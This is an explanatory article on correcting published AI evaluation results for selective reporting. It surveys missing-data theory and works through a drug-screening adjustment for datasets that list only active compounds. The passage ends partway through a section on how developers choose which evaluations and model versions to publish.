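# Correcting published AI evaluation results for selective reporting: what a drug-screening adjustment can and cannot recover

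## Selective reporting and the kinds of missing data

Selective reporting is publication that depends on how a result turned out. It can arise wherever the people who run tests also choose which results to release, including in AI evaluation. Suppose a developer runs 50 evaluations of a new AI model and publishes 20, all of them passes. The published results don't show how the developer chose those 20, and a reader needs to know that to judge the other 30. If the developer chose them at random, the rest probably passed too, because if even five of the 50 had failed, a random draw of 20 would have missed all five only about 7% of the time. If the developer published every pass and withheld every failure, the other 30 all failed.

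Drug discovery has the same problem, because screening datasets often list only the compounds that worked. Watson, Cortes-Ciriano and Watson (2020) proposed a statistical adjustment for it in *A semi-supervised learning framework for quantitative structure-activity regression modelling*. No published study appears to have applied that adjustment to AI evaluations. How much it or any other correction could help with the 30 missing results depends first on why they are missing.

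### Evaluations and favourable results

An evaluation is a defined test of an AI model that yields a score. Many evaluations are benchmarks, in which the tester runs the model on a fixed set of questions or tasks and marks its outputs. The score is typically the average accuracy over all the items (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*). Other evaluations involve people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with trials that give some participants access to an AI system and compare their performance with that of participants without it. Safety evaluations test for hazards, such as whether a model will help a user make a biological weapon. Developers commonly publish results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities,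 risks and testing. The evaluation suite is every evaluation that could bear on a claim about the model, whether or not anyone ran it or published the result.

A favourable result is one that supports what the developer wants to claim, such as a high score on a programming test or a low score on a test for a hazard. The same score can be favourable for one claim and unfavourable for another, as when a high score at finding software flaws supports a claim that the model is useful but undermines a claim that it is safe. A pass here means a score on the favourable side of a fixed threshold. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) offers some evidence that favourable results are more likely to be published, since it found developers' own reporting weak where negative findings could bring reputational or regulatory trouble.

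### Why a result is missing

Let X be the features of an evaluation that a reader could know without seeing its result, such as its subject, its format and who wrote it. Let Y be the result, coded so that higher values are more favourable. Let R be 1 if Y is published and 0 if it is not. The reporting probability is P(R = 1 | X, Y), the chance that a result is published given the evaluation's features and the result.

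R = 0 covers different kinds of events. Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, follow drug candidates from proposal to definitive testing, with some dropping out at each stage, and distinguish outcomes that nobody generated from completed studies that remain inaccessible. Similarly, a developer may never have run an evaluation, or may have run it and withheld the result. If the evaluation was never run, Y is the score the model would have received. In the 50-evaluation case, every Y exists and someone at the company knows its value.

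Statisticians classify missing data by what the probability of a value being reported depends on. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates the types with a school survey that records each pupil's age, gender and obesity status.

Data are *missing completely at random* when the reporting probability is the same for every evaluation, whatever its features or result. In the survey, this happens when some pupils accidentally lose their questionnaires. For a developer, it could happen if a disk failure wiped 30 of 50 result files before anyone had read them. The surviving 20 would be a random sample of the 50, so their pass rate would be an unbiased estimate of the pass rate for all 50.

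*Missing at random* is a misleading name, as several statisticians have complained. It means that the probability of reporting can depend on an evaluation's features but, among evaluations that share those features, not on the result: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). In the survey, older teenagers rebel and refuse to give their weight, but within an age group the refusers are no heavier than the rest. As an invented AI example, suppose a developer runs 30 programming evaluations and 20 evaluations in less common languages. Its translators are slow, so it publishes 24 of the first kind, including 18 passes, and only 5 of the second, including 2 passes. The raw published pass rate is 20 out of 29, or 69%. A reader who knows how many evaluations of each kind the developer ran can get a better estimate by weighting each kind's published pass rate by its share of the 50: 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 40% =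 61%. Mohan and Pearl recover the survey's figures in the same way, age group by age group.

Data are *missing not at random* when the probability of reporting a result depends on the result itself, even after accounting for all the observed features. This happens when obese pupils leave a question about their weight blank out of embarrassment, or when a developer drops an evaluation from the system card because the model did badly on it. The distortion can be large even if some failures are published. Suppose half of 100 evaluations are passes, and the developer publishes 90% of the passes and 10% of the failures. The public then sees 45 passes and 5 failures, a pass rate of 90% instead of the true 50%. Weighting by subject will not correct this, because the published results within each subject are still the better ones. Ordinary statistical packages will not correct it either, because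 almost all of them, as Mohan and Pearl point out, implicitly assume one of the two milder types of missing data.

Whether a rule leaves results missing at random or not at random depends on what the reader can put into X. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses redaction limits under which a developer could remove security-sensitive or commercially confidential material from an outside review, but could not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable. A redaction rule based on sensitivity can still hide results according to their value, at least for hazards. A finding that a model gives working instructions for a weapon is security-sensitive because of how the test came out, while a finding that it gives none is probably safe to print.

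The statistician Donald Rubin introduced "missing at random" in 1976 as a condition on the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) documents that most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The two definitions differ when a developer has a policy of hiding failures but publishes all its results because its model passes every test. Those data meet Rubin's condition, but they are not missing at random under the broader definition, because the developer would have hidden any failure. The broader definition is better for judging a developer's reporting, since the policy will still apply when the next model does worse.

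### Censored and truncated records

Missing results also differ in how much the reader knows about them. A result is *censored* when the reader knows that the test took place and that the score fell below some bar, but not what the score was. A result is *truncated* when it is missing from the record altogether, so the reader does not know it exists. *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the two by whether the fraction of hidden items is known, as it is with censoring but not with truncation. Its historical example of truncation is Francis Galton's 1897 study of American trotting horses. A horse qualified for registration by covering a mile in no more than two and a half minutes while pulling a cart and driver of at least 150 pounds. Nobody kept records of the slower horses, or of how many there were.

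In the 50-evaluation case, the kind of missing data depends on what the developer discloses. If it says that it ran 50 evaluations and published every pass, the other 30 are censored, and the reader knows that the model passed 40%. If it gives the total but not how it chose which results to publish, the other 30 may be failures or passes left out for space. If it publishes the 20 passes without a total, the data are truncated, and the passes could have come from 20 evaluations or from 2,000. The malaria screening data that Watson and colleagues used fall between censored and truncated, because they list only the active compounds but come with a count of how many the company screened.

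Results in system cards tend to be truncated unless the developer chooses otherwise. Someone reading the results of an established school examination could notice that a subject was missing, but readers of AI test results have less to check against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systematic evaluations of the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as limited and lacking standardisation. Truncation also makes it harder to correct for data missing at random, because the weights in the programming example came from knowing how many evaluations of each kind the developer had run.

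### Identification

A longer record reduces imprecision, the kind of uncertainty that makes an estimate from 20 results rougher than one from 2,000, and sometimes that is enough. But the problem with selective reporting is mostly one of identification. A quantity is *identified* if the available type of data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value if there were unlimited data. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, treats identification as a question that comes before estimation, because if a quantity is not identified, no estimator can be relied on to approach the right answer as the data grow.

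A little algebra shows where the 50-evaluation case fails. Let p be the base rate, the share of all tested evaluations that pass. Let a be the reporting probability of a pass and b that of a failure. If the developer states how many evaluations it ran, the record supplies two numbers:

- published passes as a share of all evaluations: a × p = 0.4
- published failures as a share of all evaluations: b × (1 − p) = 0

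There are three unknowns and two equations, so different base rates can fit the same published record. The base rate could be 100%, with the developer publishing two passes in five; 80%, with half the passes and no failures published; or 40%, with every pass and no failures published. These possibilities are *observationally equivalent*, a term that *Sequentially additive nonignorable missing data modeling using auxiliary marginal information* (2019) applies to any two full sets of probabilities that imply the same probabilities for what is observed.

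Now let the developer run 5,000 evaluations and publish 2,000, all passes. Both equations stay exactly as they were. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, makes the general point: a larger sample brings new observations, but it also brings further missing ones, and only better data can help. He splits the population into its observed and missing parts, which for the pass rate gives

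P(pass) = P(pass | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(pass | R = 0) × P(R = 0).

With the case's numbers, this is 1 × 0.4 plus an unknown × 0.6. More results of the same kind make the estimates of 1, 0.4 and 0.6 more precise, but they don't narrow down the unknown.

Extra assumptions or outside information can close the gap. If an auditor established that the developer publishes half of its passes, then a = 0.5 and the base rate must be 80%. Mohan and Pearl give a subtler route, for data in which a value causes its own disappearance. Their example concerns people who hide their incomes but whose work experience is on file. Carried over to evaluations, again with invented numbers, it runs like this. A developer lists all its evaluations by title, and half of them are adversarial, meaning that the testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Among the published passes 20% are adversarial, and among the published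 failures 70%. If publication depends on the result and on nothing else, the same percentages hold for the unpublished passes and failures, and the base rate has to satisfy

0.2 × p + 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.5,

which gives p = 0.4. So results missing not at random are not always beyond recovery. But the method needs some published failures to supply the 70%. A developer that publishes only passes leaves that number blank.

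Assumptions about the shape of the distribution can also help correct for selection. Galton assumed that the horses' times followed a normal curve before selection, and estimated its centre and spread from the fast horses alone. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that such a reconstruction can be made arbitrarily accurate if the analyst can check, for any value, whether it would have been revealed. They also prove that without that knowledge, infinitely many observations cannot guarantee even a crude approximation. Galton knew the qualifying time, but a reader of a system card usually has to guess the publication threshold, if there was a single one.

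### The share passed, the average score and the worst failure

So far the quantity of interest has been the base rate, the share of evaluations that the model passes. A reader may instead want the average score over the suite or the severity of the worst failure. An average might be enough for a company choosing between two models for office work. A regulator asking whether a model could help cause a mass-casualty attack has much more reason to care about the worst result.

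The same published record constrains some of these quantities much more tightly than others. In the following example, scores run from 0 to 100, the pass bar is 70, and each of the 20 published evaluations scored 85.

| Scores of the 30 unpublished evaluations | Share passed | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 85 | 100% | 85 | 85 |
| All 65 | 40% | 73 | 65 |
| 29 at 65, one at 5 | 40% | 71.8 | 5 |
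| All 20 | 40% | 46 | 20 |

If the developer confirms that the 30 fell below the bar, the first row drops out and the share passed is 40%. The average can still lie between 34, if all 30 scored zero, and just under 76. The lowest score could be anything below 70. Lowering one evaluation's score from 65 to 5 reduces the average by little more than a point and the lowest score by 60.

Corrections for selective reporting are better suited to estimating a share or an average than to identifying the worst failure. A share or an average can still be estimated reasonably well after a few bad guesses about individual evaluations, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The worst failure depends on a single evaluation, quite possibly of a kind that appears nowhere in the published record. Even that evaluation's score may be a poor guide to the failure's severity, since a model that gives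 dangerous help in 2% of attempts scores well on a test that counts refusals. Watson and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem in drug screening, where ranking compounds by their chance of exceeding a high threshold generally gives a different order from ranking them by predicted average.

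## The drug-screening adjustment, step by step

Drug discovery often begins with a screen, in which a laboratory tests thousands or millions of small molecules (compounds) for an effect on a protein or a parasite. Compounds that have the effect are active, and the rest are inactive. Most are inactive. *Hits Discovery on the Androgen Receptor* puts the share of active compounds in real screens at roughly 0.1 to 4%. Public databases, however, often contain far more active compounds than inactive ones. The adjustment that Watson and colleagues proposed tries to reconstruct the original screen from such a database.

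### Why inactive compounds go missing

*Identifying Differences in the Performance of Machine Learning Models for Off-Targets* (Smajić, Rami and colleagues, 2023) measured the shortfall of inactive compounds in ChEMBL, a large public database of compound activity. ChEMBL had usable data on 41 of the 50 proteins the study looked up, all of which drugs should normally avoid acting on because doing so causes side effects. Inactive compounds made up 3% of the records for one dopamine receptor and under 1% for one serotonin receptor. Only four proteins had both more than 1,000 recorded compounds and an inactive share of at least 15%. By contrast, most compounds in in-house data from the drug company Roche were inactive.

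Models trained on the public records reproduce the imbalance. Smajić and colleagues trained neural networks on ChEMBL data for four proteins and tested them on results that drug companies had donated. The networks wrongly classed 49 of 80 inactive compounds as active. Networks trained on Roche's data made that mistake with only 3 of the 80, but they recognised just one of 312 active compounds in a test set drawn from ChEMBL.

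Part of the explanation is that journals prefer positive results, and academic projects usually set out to make compounds that work. *Occurrence of “Natural Selection” in Successful Small Molecule Drug Discovery* adds that a published project history covers only a small proportion of the molecules its chemists made, and tends to emphasise the better ones. Researchers also retest known active compounds on other proteins, and according to *Analyzing compound activity records and promiscuity degrees in light of publication statistics*, they typically leave the negative results out of their papers. The bias varies between targets, though. In *The pursuit of accurate predictive models of the bioactivity of small molecules*, Martinez-Mayorga, Rosas-Jiménez and colleagues (2024) found that active compounds outnumbered inactive ones for 58% of the targets in ChEMBL, inactive ones outnumbered active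 ones for 31%, and the remaining 11% were balanced.

### The malaria screen and the unlabelled pool

Watson and colleagues worked with an extreme case. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline had screened 1,985,056 compounds against *Plasmodium falciparum*, a parasite that causes malaria. Its published dataset, the Tres Cantos Antimalarial Set, gives the structures and activities of the 13,533 compounds that cut the parasite's growth by at least 80% at 2 micromolar. The company did not release the structures of the other 1.97 million.

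The publication threshold and the base rate (13,533 out of 1,985,056, or 0.68%) are both known here. But the record has no information on which kinds of compound failed, which a chemist needs when deciding what to test next. An ordinary predictive model cannot supply it, because a model trained only on compounds above the threshold will predict a value above the threshold for almost any compound, including those that would fall below it.

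The adjustment fills the gap with an unlabelled pool, a list without results of the kind of compounds the company could have screened. Watson and colleagues took their pool from the catalogue of MolPort, a compound vendor. They removed 2,044 entries that matched known actives, which left 7,228,997.

They explain the idea with a map. Suppose surveyors measure the altitude at random points but record only the points above a certain height. If the recorded points bunch together, the land must have distinct uplands and lowlands, so a new point close to a recorded one is probably high too. If the recorded points are scattered as random points would be, the terrain is jagged, and being close to a recorded point is little help in predicting a new point's height. Chemists do not sample the map of possible compounds evenly, so the pool is needed to show how densely compounds lie in each region before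 anyone can judge whether the actives are unusually bunched.

The adjustment assumes that the pool came from the same process as the compounds the company screened. Watson and colleagues call this assumption generally untestable, although some departures from it leave detectable signs. There is reason to doubt it here, because a vendor's catalogue lists what anyone can buy, whereas most of the Tres Cantos actives came from GlaxoSmithKline's internal projects. The 2,044 matches are only about 15% of the published actives.

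### Distance between compounds

The method needs a measure of the distance between compounds. Watson and colleagues described each compound by a fingerprint, a row of 128 zeros and ones in which a one marks the presence of certain chemical substructures. A formula assigns substructures to positions in the row. Different substructures can be assigned to the same position, and different compounds can have the same fingerprint.

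The Tanimoto distance compares two fingerprints:

distance = 1 − (substructures in both compounds) / (substructures in at least one of them).

Suppose compound A has ones at positions 1, 4, 7 and 9, and compound B has ones at positions 1, 4, 9, 12 and 15. They share three of the six positions where either has a one, so the distance is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The distance ranges from 0 for identical fingerprints to 1 for fingerprints with no ones in common. Positions where both compounds have a zero are ignored, because lacking the same substructure is weak evidence that two compounds are similar. The distance *d* from a compound to the set of known actives is its distance to the nearest one.

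The distance between compounds is useful here only if closer compounds tend to have more similar activity. Watson and colleagues checked this on pairs of active compounds and found that activity differed less within close pairs than within distant ones. Fingerprints with 1,024 positions were only slightly more informative than those with 128, so the team kept the shorter version.

Tanimoto distance still misses many chemical relationships. Schottlender, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Tanimoto* that 60% of the pairs of similarly active compounds in ChEMBL have a similarity below 0.30 (a distance above 0.70). This mostly makes the adjustment's estimates less sharp. If actives lay no closer to one another than to random compounds, the method would assign every compound roughly the base rate, which would be correct on average but no help in choosing between compounds.

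### The chance that a compound is active

The central step is Bayes' rule, which turns information about how far active compounds lie from one another into the chance that a compound at a given distance is active:

P(active | *d*) = P(active) × p(*d* | active) / p(*d*).

P(active) is the base rate, p(*d* | active) is how common the distance *d* is among active compounds, and p(*d*) is how common it is in the pool of all compounds that could have been screened. A distance that is much more common among actives than in the pool raises a compound's chance of being active above the base rate. The table shows the arithmetic with invented shares and the real base rate of 0.68%.

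| Distance to nearest known active | Share of actives | Share of pool | Ratio | Estimated chance of being active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 30% | 0.25% | 120 | 82% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 25% | 1% | 25 | 17% |
| 0.2 to 0.35 | 30% | 18.75% | 1.6 | 1.1% |
| Over 0.35 | 15% | 80% | 0.19 | 0.13% |

Averaging the chances in the last column over the pool gives 0.68% again, because Bayes' rule spreads the base rate over the compounds but cannot correct it. If the true base rate were twice as high, every figure in the column would be half what it should be.

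Each of the three terms needs its own estimate. The estimate of p(*d*) is the distribution of distances from compounds in a sample of the pool to their nearest known actives.

To estimate p(*d* | active), Watson and colleagues split the known actives at random into two halves and measured the distance from each compound in one half to its nearest neighbour in the other. They needed the split because every known active is at distance zero from itself. They repeated it five times, giving about 67,000 distances. These distances are slightly too long, because half the set offers fewer neighbours than the whole. Splitting the actives into more parts would reduce this bias but make the estimate noisier, because the comparison sets would be nearly identical to one another. When they varied the split, the bias made no difference to the smoothed curve.

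The base rate came from GlaxoSmithKline's count of the compounds it had screened. For the many datasets that lack such a count, Watson and colleagues offer a way to estimate the base rate from the distances alone.

### The limit argument for an unknown base rate

They assume that a compound almost identical to an active one is itself active. As *d* approaches zero, P(active | *d*) then approaches 1, and Bayes' rule can be rearranged to give

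P(active) = the limit, as *d* approaches 0, of p(*d*) / p(*d* | active).

If very short distances were 147 times as common among actives as in the pool, the base rate would be 1/147, or 0.68%. This argument would be valuable if it held, because we could use it to recover the base rate from a truncated record.

How well it works depends on how closely the assumption holds at the shortest distances available. In the invented table, the band under 0.1 gives a ratio of 120 and so an estimate of 0.83%, which is too high because only 82% of the compounds in that band are active. In real data, the active share can be much lower. *Do structurally similar molecules have similar biological activity?* (2002) used follow-up measurements from 115 screens and found that a compound with a similarity of at least 0.85 to an active one had only a 30% chance of being active itself. That study used a different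 kind of fingerprint, and compounds with a similarity of 0.85 are not quite identical. But if the chance levelled off at 30% near distance zero, the limit argument would give a base rate of 2.3% instead of 0.68%.

Martinez-Mayorga and colleagues describe one reason the chance might level off. Chemists regularly find *activity cliffs*, pairs of compounds with very similar structures but very different activity. A 128-position fingerprint can also miss a small change that destroys a compound's effect.

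### Smoothing the curve and resampling the pool

Distances near zero are rare in the pool, so a few compounds can greatly change a ratio calculated there. Watson and colleagues smoothed both distributions by replacing each observed distance with a small bell-shaped curve and adding the curves. The ratio at distance zero depends heavily on the width of these bells, called the bandwidth. Watson and colleagues required the final curve to fall steadily with distance and to give a probability of about 1 at *d* = 0.

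Another difficulty with the pool was that compounds in the early files of MolPort's catalogue, which came in 15 numbered files, were much closer to the known actives than those in the later ones. The company could not explain the order. Watson and colleagues suspect that the database grew over time, so that the early files hold compounds that are easier to make and more likely to appear in other collections.

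The estimate depends on the composition of the pool. Suppose that 0.5% of the compounds GlaxoSmithKline screened were within 0.1 of a known active, rather than the 0.25% in the table. The true chance in that band would then be 41%, half of the estimate. If the pool instead contained only 0.1% of such close compounds, the formula would return an impossible probability of 204%, which is one visible sign of a mismatched pool.

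Watson and colleagues dealt with the ordering by sampling more compounds from some files than from others. They picked a distance, counted how many compounds in each file had their nearest active at that distance, and sampled from each file in proportion to the count. A short distance favours the early files. They tried ten distances between 0 and 0.45, drew ten samples of 100,000 compounds for each, and searched in every sample for the bandwidth that made the probability at distance zero equal 1. The median of the hundred bandwidths was 0.09. They then fixed the bandwidth at 0.09 and found that a sampling distance of 0.15 again gave a probability of 1.

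Watson and colleagues tuned the curve to be right at distance zero, so its value there is no evidence that the method works. The tuning also relied on the assumption behind the limit argument, that the probability reaches 1 at distance zero, so the same assumption can't then be used to find the base rate. It can fix the bandwidth and the mix of files if the base rate is already known, but otherwise it would have to supply the base rate as well, and different bandwidths would give different answers. They demonstrated the full method only on a dataset that came with a count.

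### From active to highly active

A compound that barely passes the screen is of limited use to a drug company. What Watson and colleagues wanted to know was the chance that a new compound's activity *y* would reach some much higher target *T*. An inactive compound cannot reach it, so

P(*y* ≥ *T* | *d*) = P(*y* ≥ *T* | active, *d*) × P(active | *d*).

Bayes' rule has just given the second factor. The first requires a model of how potent the active compounds are. The measure of activity is pIC50, the negative logarithm of the concentration that halves the parasite's growth, so each one-unit increase means a compound is ten times more potent. The published active compounds all have values above 5.7, which means they halve growth at concentrations below 2 micromolar.

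Watson and colleagues trained two standard types of model to predict pIC50 from fingerprints: a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its coefficients small. Both are less accurate for compounds unlike those in the training data. To measure this loss of accuracy, they took an active compound, removed every other active within a chosen distance of it, refitted the model on what was left and predicted the compound's activity. They did this across the dataset for ten distances and drew a smooth curve through the results.

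The curve gives a factor, β(*d*), that pulls predictions towards the average as the distance grows. The average pIC50 in the dataset is 6.25, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the random forest predicts 6.85 for a new compound and β at that compound's distance is 0.4, the adjusted prediction is 6.25 + 0.4 × (6.85 − 6.25) = 6.49. Plots for 24 other proteins showed the same general decline, although some of the decline arises because removing the neighbours leaves the model with less data.

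A compound predicted at 6.49 could still have a true value above 7, so the method also needs a spread around the prediction. Watson and colleagues took this spread from the typical difference in activity between two actives at that distance. For the shape of the distribution, they averaged a normal curve and Student's *t* distribution, which has heavier tails. With a normal curve alone, the expected number of compounds with a pIC50 of 8 or more would be 0.08 out of 13,533, but the actual number is 170. They described the averaged curve as an extremely crude fit that was good enough for the purpose.

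Under a plain normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, a compound with an adjusted prediction of 6.49 has about a 10% chance of reaching 7 if it is active. If it lies in the table's second band, it has a 17% chance of being active, so its overall chance of reaching 7 is about 1.7%. The unadjusted model gives only a prediction of 6.85, which looks close to 7.

The method behaves sensibly at the extremes. If a compound is unlike anything in the data, the method uses only the base rate and the average activity of the known actives. It returns roughly the measured value for a compound identical to a known active.

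### The ranking test

Watson and colleagues tested whether the adjustment helps to find good compounds by hiding the most potent actives among compounds from the pool and measuring how quickly each method found them. They trained the models on actives with a pIC50 below 7.0 or below 7.5. The hidden compounds were the 237 actives at 7.5 or above, or the 170 at 8.0 or above, mixed with 500,000 compounds from MolPort. The MolPort compounds were closer to the Tres Cantos set in some runs than in others, to show how much the choice mattered. They compared four scores, each adding something to the one before.

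| Score | What it ranks compounds by |
|---|---|
| S0 | The activity that the unadjusted model predicts |
| S1 | S0 pulled towards the average according to distance |
| S2 | S1 multiplied by the chance that the compound is active |
| S3 | The chance that the compound reaches the target activity, including the chance that it is active |

The published formula for S3 centres the distribution of activities on S2, but the accompanying explanation centres it on S1. Only the explanation fits the equation for *T* above. S2 already includes the chance of being active, so the formula counts that chance twice.

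S3 came first in four of eight tests, and no other score beat it consistently. S1, which does not account for selective reporting, came closest. Among the first 1,000 compounds chosen, a realistic number for a drug project, S3 did better than S0 throughout. In the hardest version, with training data below 7.0 and hidden compounds above 8.0, Watson and colleagues found that S3 with random forests stayed ahead for about the first 10,000 choices, and that its lead was larger with ridge regression. Over the whole ranking, though, the unadjusted random forest did almost as well.

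S2 did substantially worse than the unadjusted model in three of four set-ups, even though its predictions are more realistic on average. This is probably because the chance of being active varies far more than predicted activity does, perhaps several hundredfold against a few tens of per cent. S2 therefore ranks compounds mainly by how close they are to known actives, and penalises unusual compounds that might be exceptionally potent. S3 penalises them less, because the probability of reaching a high target rises steeply with predicted activity. Watson and colleagues illustrate the general point with a model that predicts the overall average for every compound, which is sensible but useless for choosing between compounds.

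Even these results are hard to interpret, because the test counted every MolPort compound as a miss, although nobody had tested them against the parasite. If the catalogue resembled GlaxoSmithKline's library, 500,000 of its compounds would include about 3,400 actives, about 43 of them with a pIC50 of 8 or more. A method that ranked those 43 at the top would score worse for doing so. *Coarse composition suffices* (2026), a study of antimicrobial peptides, has the same problem, so it treats one of its accuracy figures as a lower bound. It regards unreported activities as unlabelled instead of negative, as is usual in positive-unlabelled learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with such data.

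The other feature may have favoured the scores that use distance. The training compounds and the hidden compounds all came from GlaxoSmithKline's library, while the rest came from a vendor. Drug companies make compounds in families of close relatives, so a short distance to a known active may partly reflect a compound's source rather than its activity. Hiding the potent compounds among measured inactives from the same library would have removed both problems.

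### What the test left unchecked

The test measured how well the method ranked compounds, and the ranking would be the same if every probability were ten times too high. Nobody checked whether about 20% of the compounds given a 20% chance of being active were in fact active. That check requires compounds that were tested and found inactive, which the Tres Cantos release did not include.

Such data did exist. *Chemical genetics of Plasmodium falciparum* (2010), published in the same issue of *Nature* as GlaxoSmithKline's screen, disclosed the structures and activities of all 309,474 chemicals tested. One could hide the failures in that dataset, apply the adjustment to the passes and compare the estimated probabilities with the real results. GlaxoSmithKline also kept data on its inactive compounds. *MAIP* (Bosc, Felix and colleagues, 2021) lists a malaria dataset from the company with 13,535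 active and 1,992,855 inactive compounds.

The method does not carry uncertainty from one step to the next. It estimates the base rate, the two distance distributions, the decline in accuracy and the spread separately, then multiplies the results as though each were exact. Watson and colleagues call this a major limitation and suggest a fully Bayesian version to fix it. They also say their estimate of the ratio between the two distributions is only approximate. Two of the three authors hold equity in Evariste Technologies, where the lead author works.

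The published passes are not perfectly reliable either. *Novel 2-Phenoxyanilide Congeners Derived from a Hit Structure of the TCAMS* followed up one promising compound from the set and could not confirm its supposed potency. The adjustment treats every listed compound as a true active, so it cannot allow for false passes.

Another limit is that the method estimates only the chance that a compound passes and the chance that it passes by a wide margin. It doesn't estimate how far a failing compound falls below the threshold. A compound that cut the parasite's growth by 79% and one that had no effect both count as inactive, and no published value lies below the threshold to show how the failures are distributed. Of the three quantities in the earlier table of 50 evaluations, the method can therefore estimate the share passed but not the lowest score. It could estimate the average only with an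 added assumption about how far the failures fall below the threshold.

### Later attempts to supply the missing inactives

Most later work has tried to obtain inactive compounds, or stand-ins for them, instead of inferring their number from the actives. The most direct way is to use the companies' own measurements without making them public. Bosc and colleagues gave five organisations the same software, had each train models privately on its own malaria data, and combined the models into a free prediction service called MAIP. In a follow-up laboratory test, also titled *MAIP*, compounds chosen with the service's help yielded 12 times as many hits as a random selection. Because the data were confidential, Bosc and colleagues never saw the underlying structures and could not directly establish which new compounds the combined model was reliable for. Watson and colleagues used distance to answer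 that question.

Other researchers have looked for failures that are already public. An, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *InertDB as a generative AI-expanded resource of biologically inactive small molecules*, searched more than 260 million test results in PubChem, a database that includes the output of many large screens. Of these results, 91.4% were inactive and only 2.8% active, so not every public source has ChEMBL's shortage of failures. An and colleagues kept only the 3,205 compounds that had gone through more than 394 tests of sufficiently varied kinds and had been inactive in all of them. They then trained a neural network on these compounds to generate similar structures, and added the 64,368 that it produced most often.

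To evaluate the collection, An and colleagues trained random forests to tell active compounds from inactive ones, using inactives from different sources, and tested them on compounds with measured results. Models trained with the 3,205 real inactives did better than those trained with random PubChem compounds. On one of the two benchmarks, models trained with either part of InertDB did about as well as those trained with the measured inactives for the same protein. The generated compounds were clearly better than random PubChem compounds on only one of the two benchmarks.

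However, InertDB does not replace the failures of a particular screen, because a compound that was inactive in 395 different tests is exceptionally inert, while one that fails against malaria may be potent against something else. The evaluation also measured ranking again, and the training sets contained at most two inactive compounds for each active one. Probabilities from models trained on that mixture would need correcting before they could be applied to a screen in which fewer than 1% of compounds pass.

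*TopU-LBVS* (2026) collects compounds that ChEMBL records as inactive against the protein in question. Its final set contains 224,440 of them. About a quarter of the compounds in the initial inactive pool had more than one measurement, and only 0.56% of those had conflicting results. Even so, *TopU-LBVS* cautions that some of the compounds may have unmeasured activity.

When there are too few real inactives, researchers often use decoys, which are compounds presumed inactive because they look unlike the known actives. Schottlender and colleagues chose decoys with a similarity below 0.30 to the active compound. By their own figures, many pairs of compounds with the same activity are just as dissimilar, so some decoys may well be active. Decoys also put an assumed link between distance and inactivity into the data, whereas Watson and colleagues at least estimated that link from the actives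 and the pool.

*Combatting over-specialization bias in growing chemical databases* (Dost, Pullar-Strecker and colleagues, 2023) recommends running new experiments instead. It explains that the bias reinforces itself because models make reliable predictions only near existing data, so researchers test more compounds there and the data become even narrower. The paper's program, *cancels*, looks for unexpected gaps in a dataset and picks compounds from a pool to fill them. The program assumes that the complete data would form smooth, roughly bell-shaped clusters, but a laboratory can test the compounds it picks, and the results can show where that assumption was wrong.

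## How AI evaluation results come to be published or withheld

GlaxoSmithKline put every compound in its library through the same test and then released the results above a threshold. An AI developer also chooses which evaluations to run, which version of the model to test and what settings to use before it chooses which results to publish. For example, a developer that considers 50 evaluations, five versions of a model and three settings (invented numbers) has 750 possible results, so a system card with 20 of them leaves out 730. Published results can also disappear or go out of date.

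| Stage | What can go missing | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing evaluations | Scores on tests that nobody ran | A blank for a well-known benchmark; nothing for an in-house test |
| Choosing a model version | Scores of the rejected versions | Usually nothing |
| Choosing settings | Scores under other prompts, answer formats or time limits | Only the settings that the developer describes |
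| Publishing | Finished results that the developer holds back | The same blank as for a test that nobody ran |
| After publication | Old scores, or updates to them | The change, if someone compares old and new records |

### Choosing which evaluations to run

Some evaluations never happen because they cost too much. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites a price of $40,000 for running nine models once on nine benchmarks, and $26,000 for testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a single reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. It also cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking the most advanced models grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. A large AI company can easily afford this, but a university or a small developer may not be able to. These gaps depend on the evaluation's price rather than its score, so they are closer to missing at random.

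Other evaluations don't happen because nobody at the company has a reason to run them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* reports interviews with ten representatives of model developers. One said that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Others mentioned a shortage of research staff or a lack of meaningful ways to measure most of the social impacts in the study. Energy use is hard to measure partly because some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal where their data centres are.

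A developer may also skip a test because it expects a bad score. The data are then missing not at random, even though the developer has no result to withhold. To outsiders, this looks the same as skipping the test for lack of money or interest.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short standard summary of a model's evaluations. Its example card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 11 capability benchmarks, but the spaces for safety evaluations and outside risk assessments are empty. Alibaba may have run no safety tests on this model, or it may have withheld the results.

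When a developer withholds the result of a test it wrote itself, readers don't see even a blank space where the result would be. Anthropic, for example, made a biology benchmark called BioMysteryBench and highlighted the results when it released its model Claude Fable 5. If a company wrote two such benchmarks and dropped the one on which its model did badly, outsiders would have no way of knowing it existed.

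### Choosing a version of the model

The best evidence of selection between versions comes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model and publishes a ranking. Companies can also test unreleased models there under anonymous labels.

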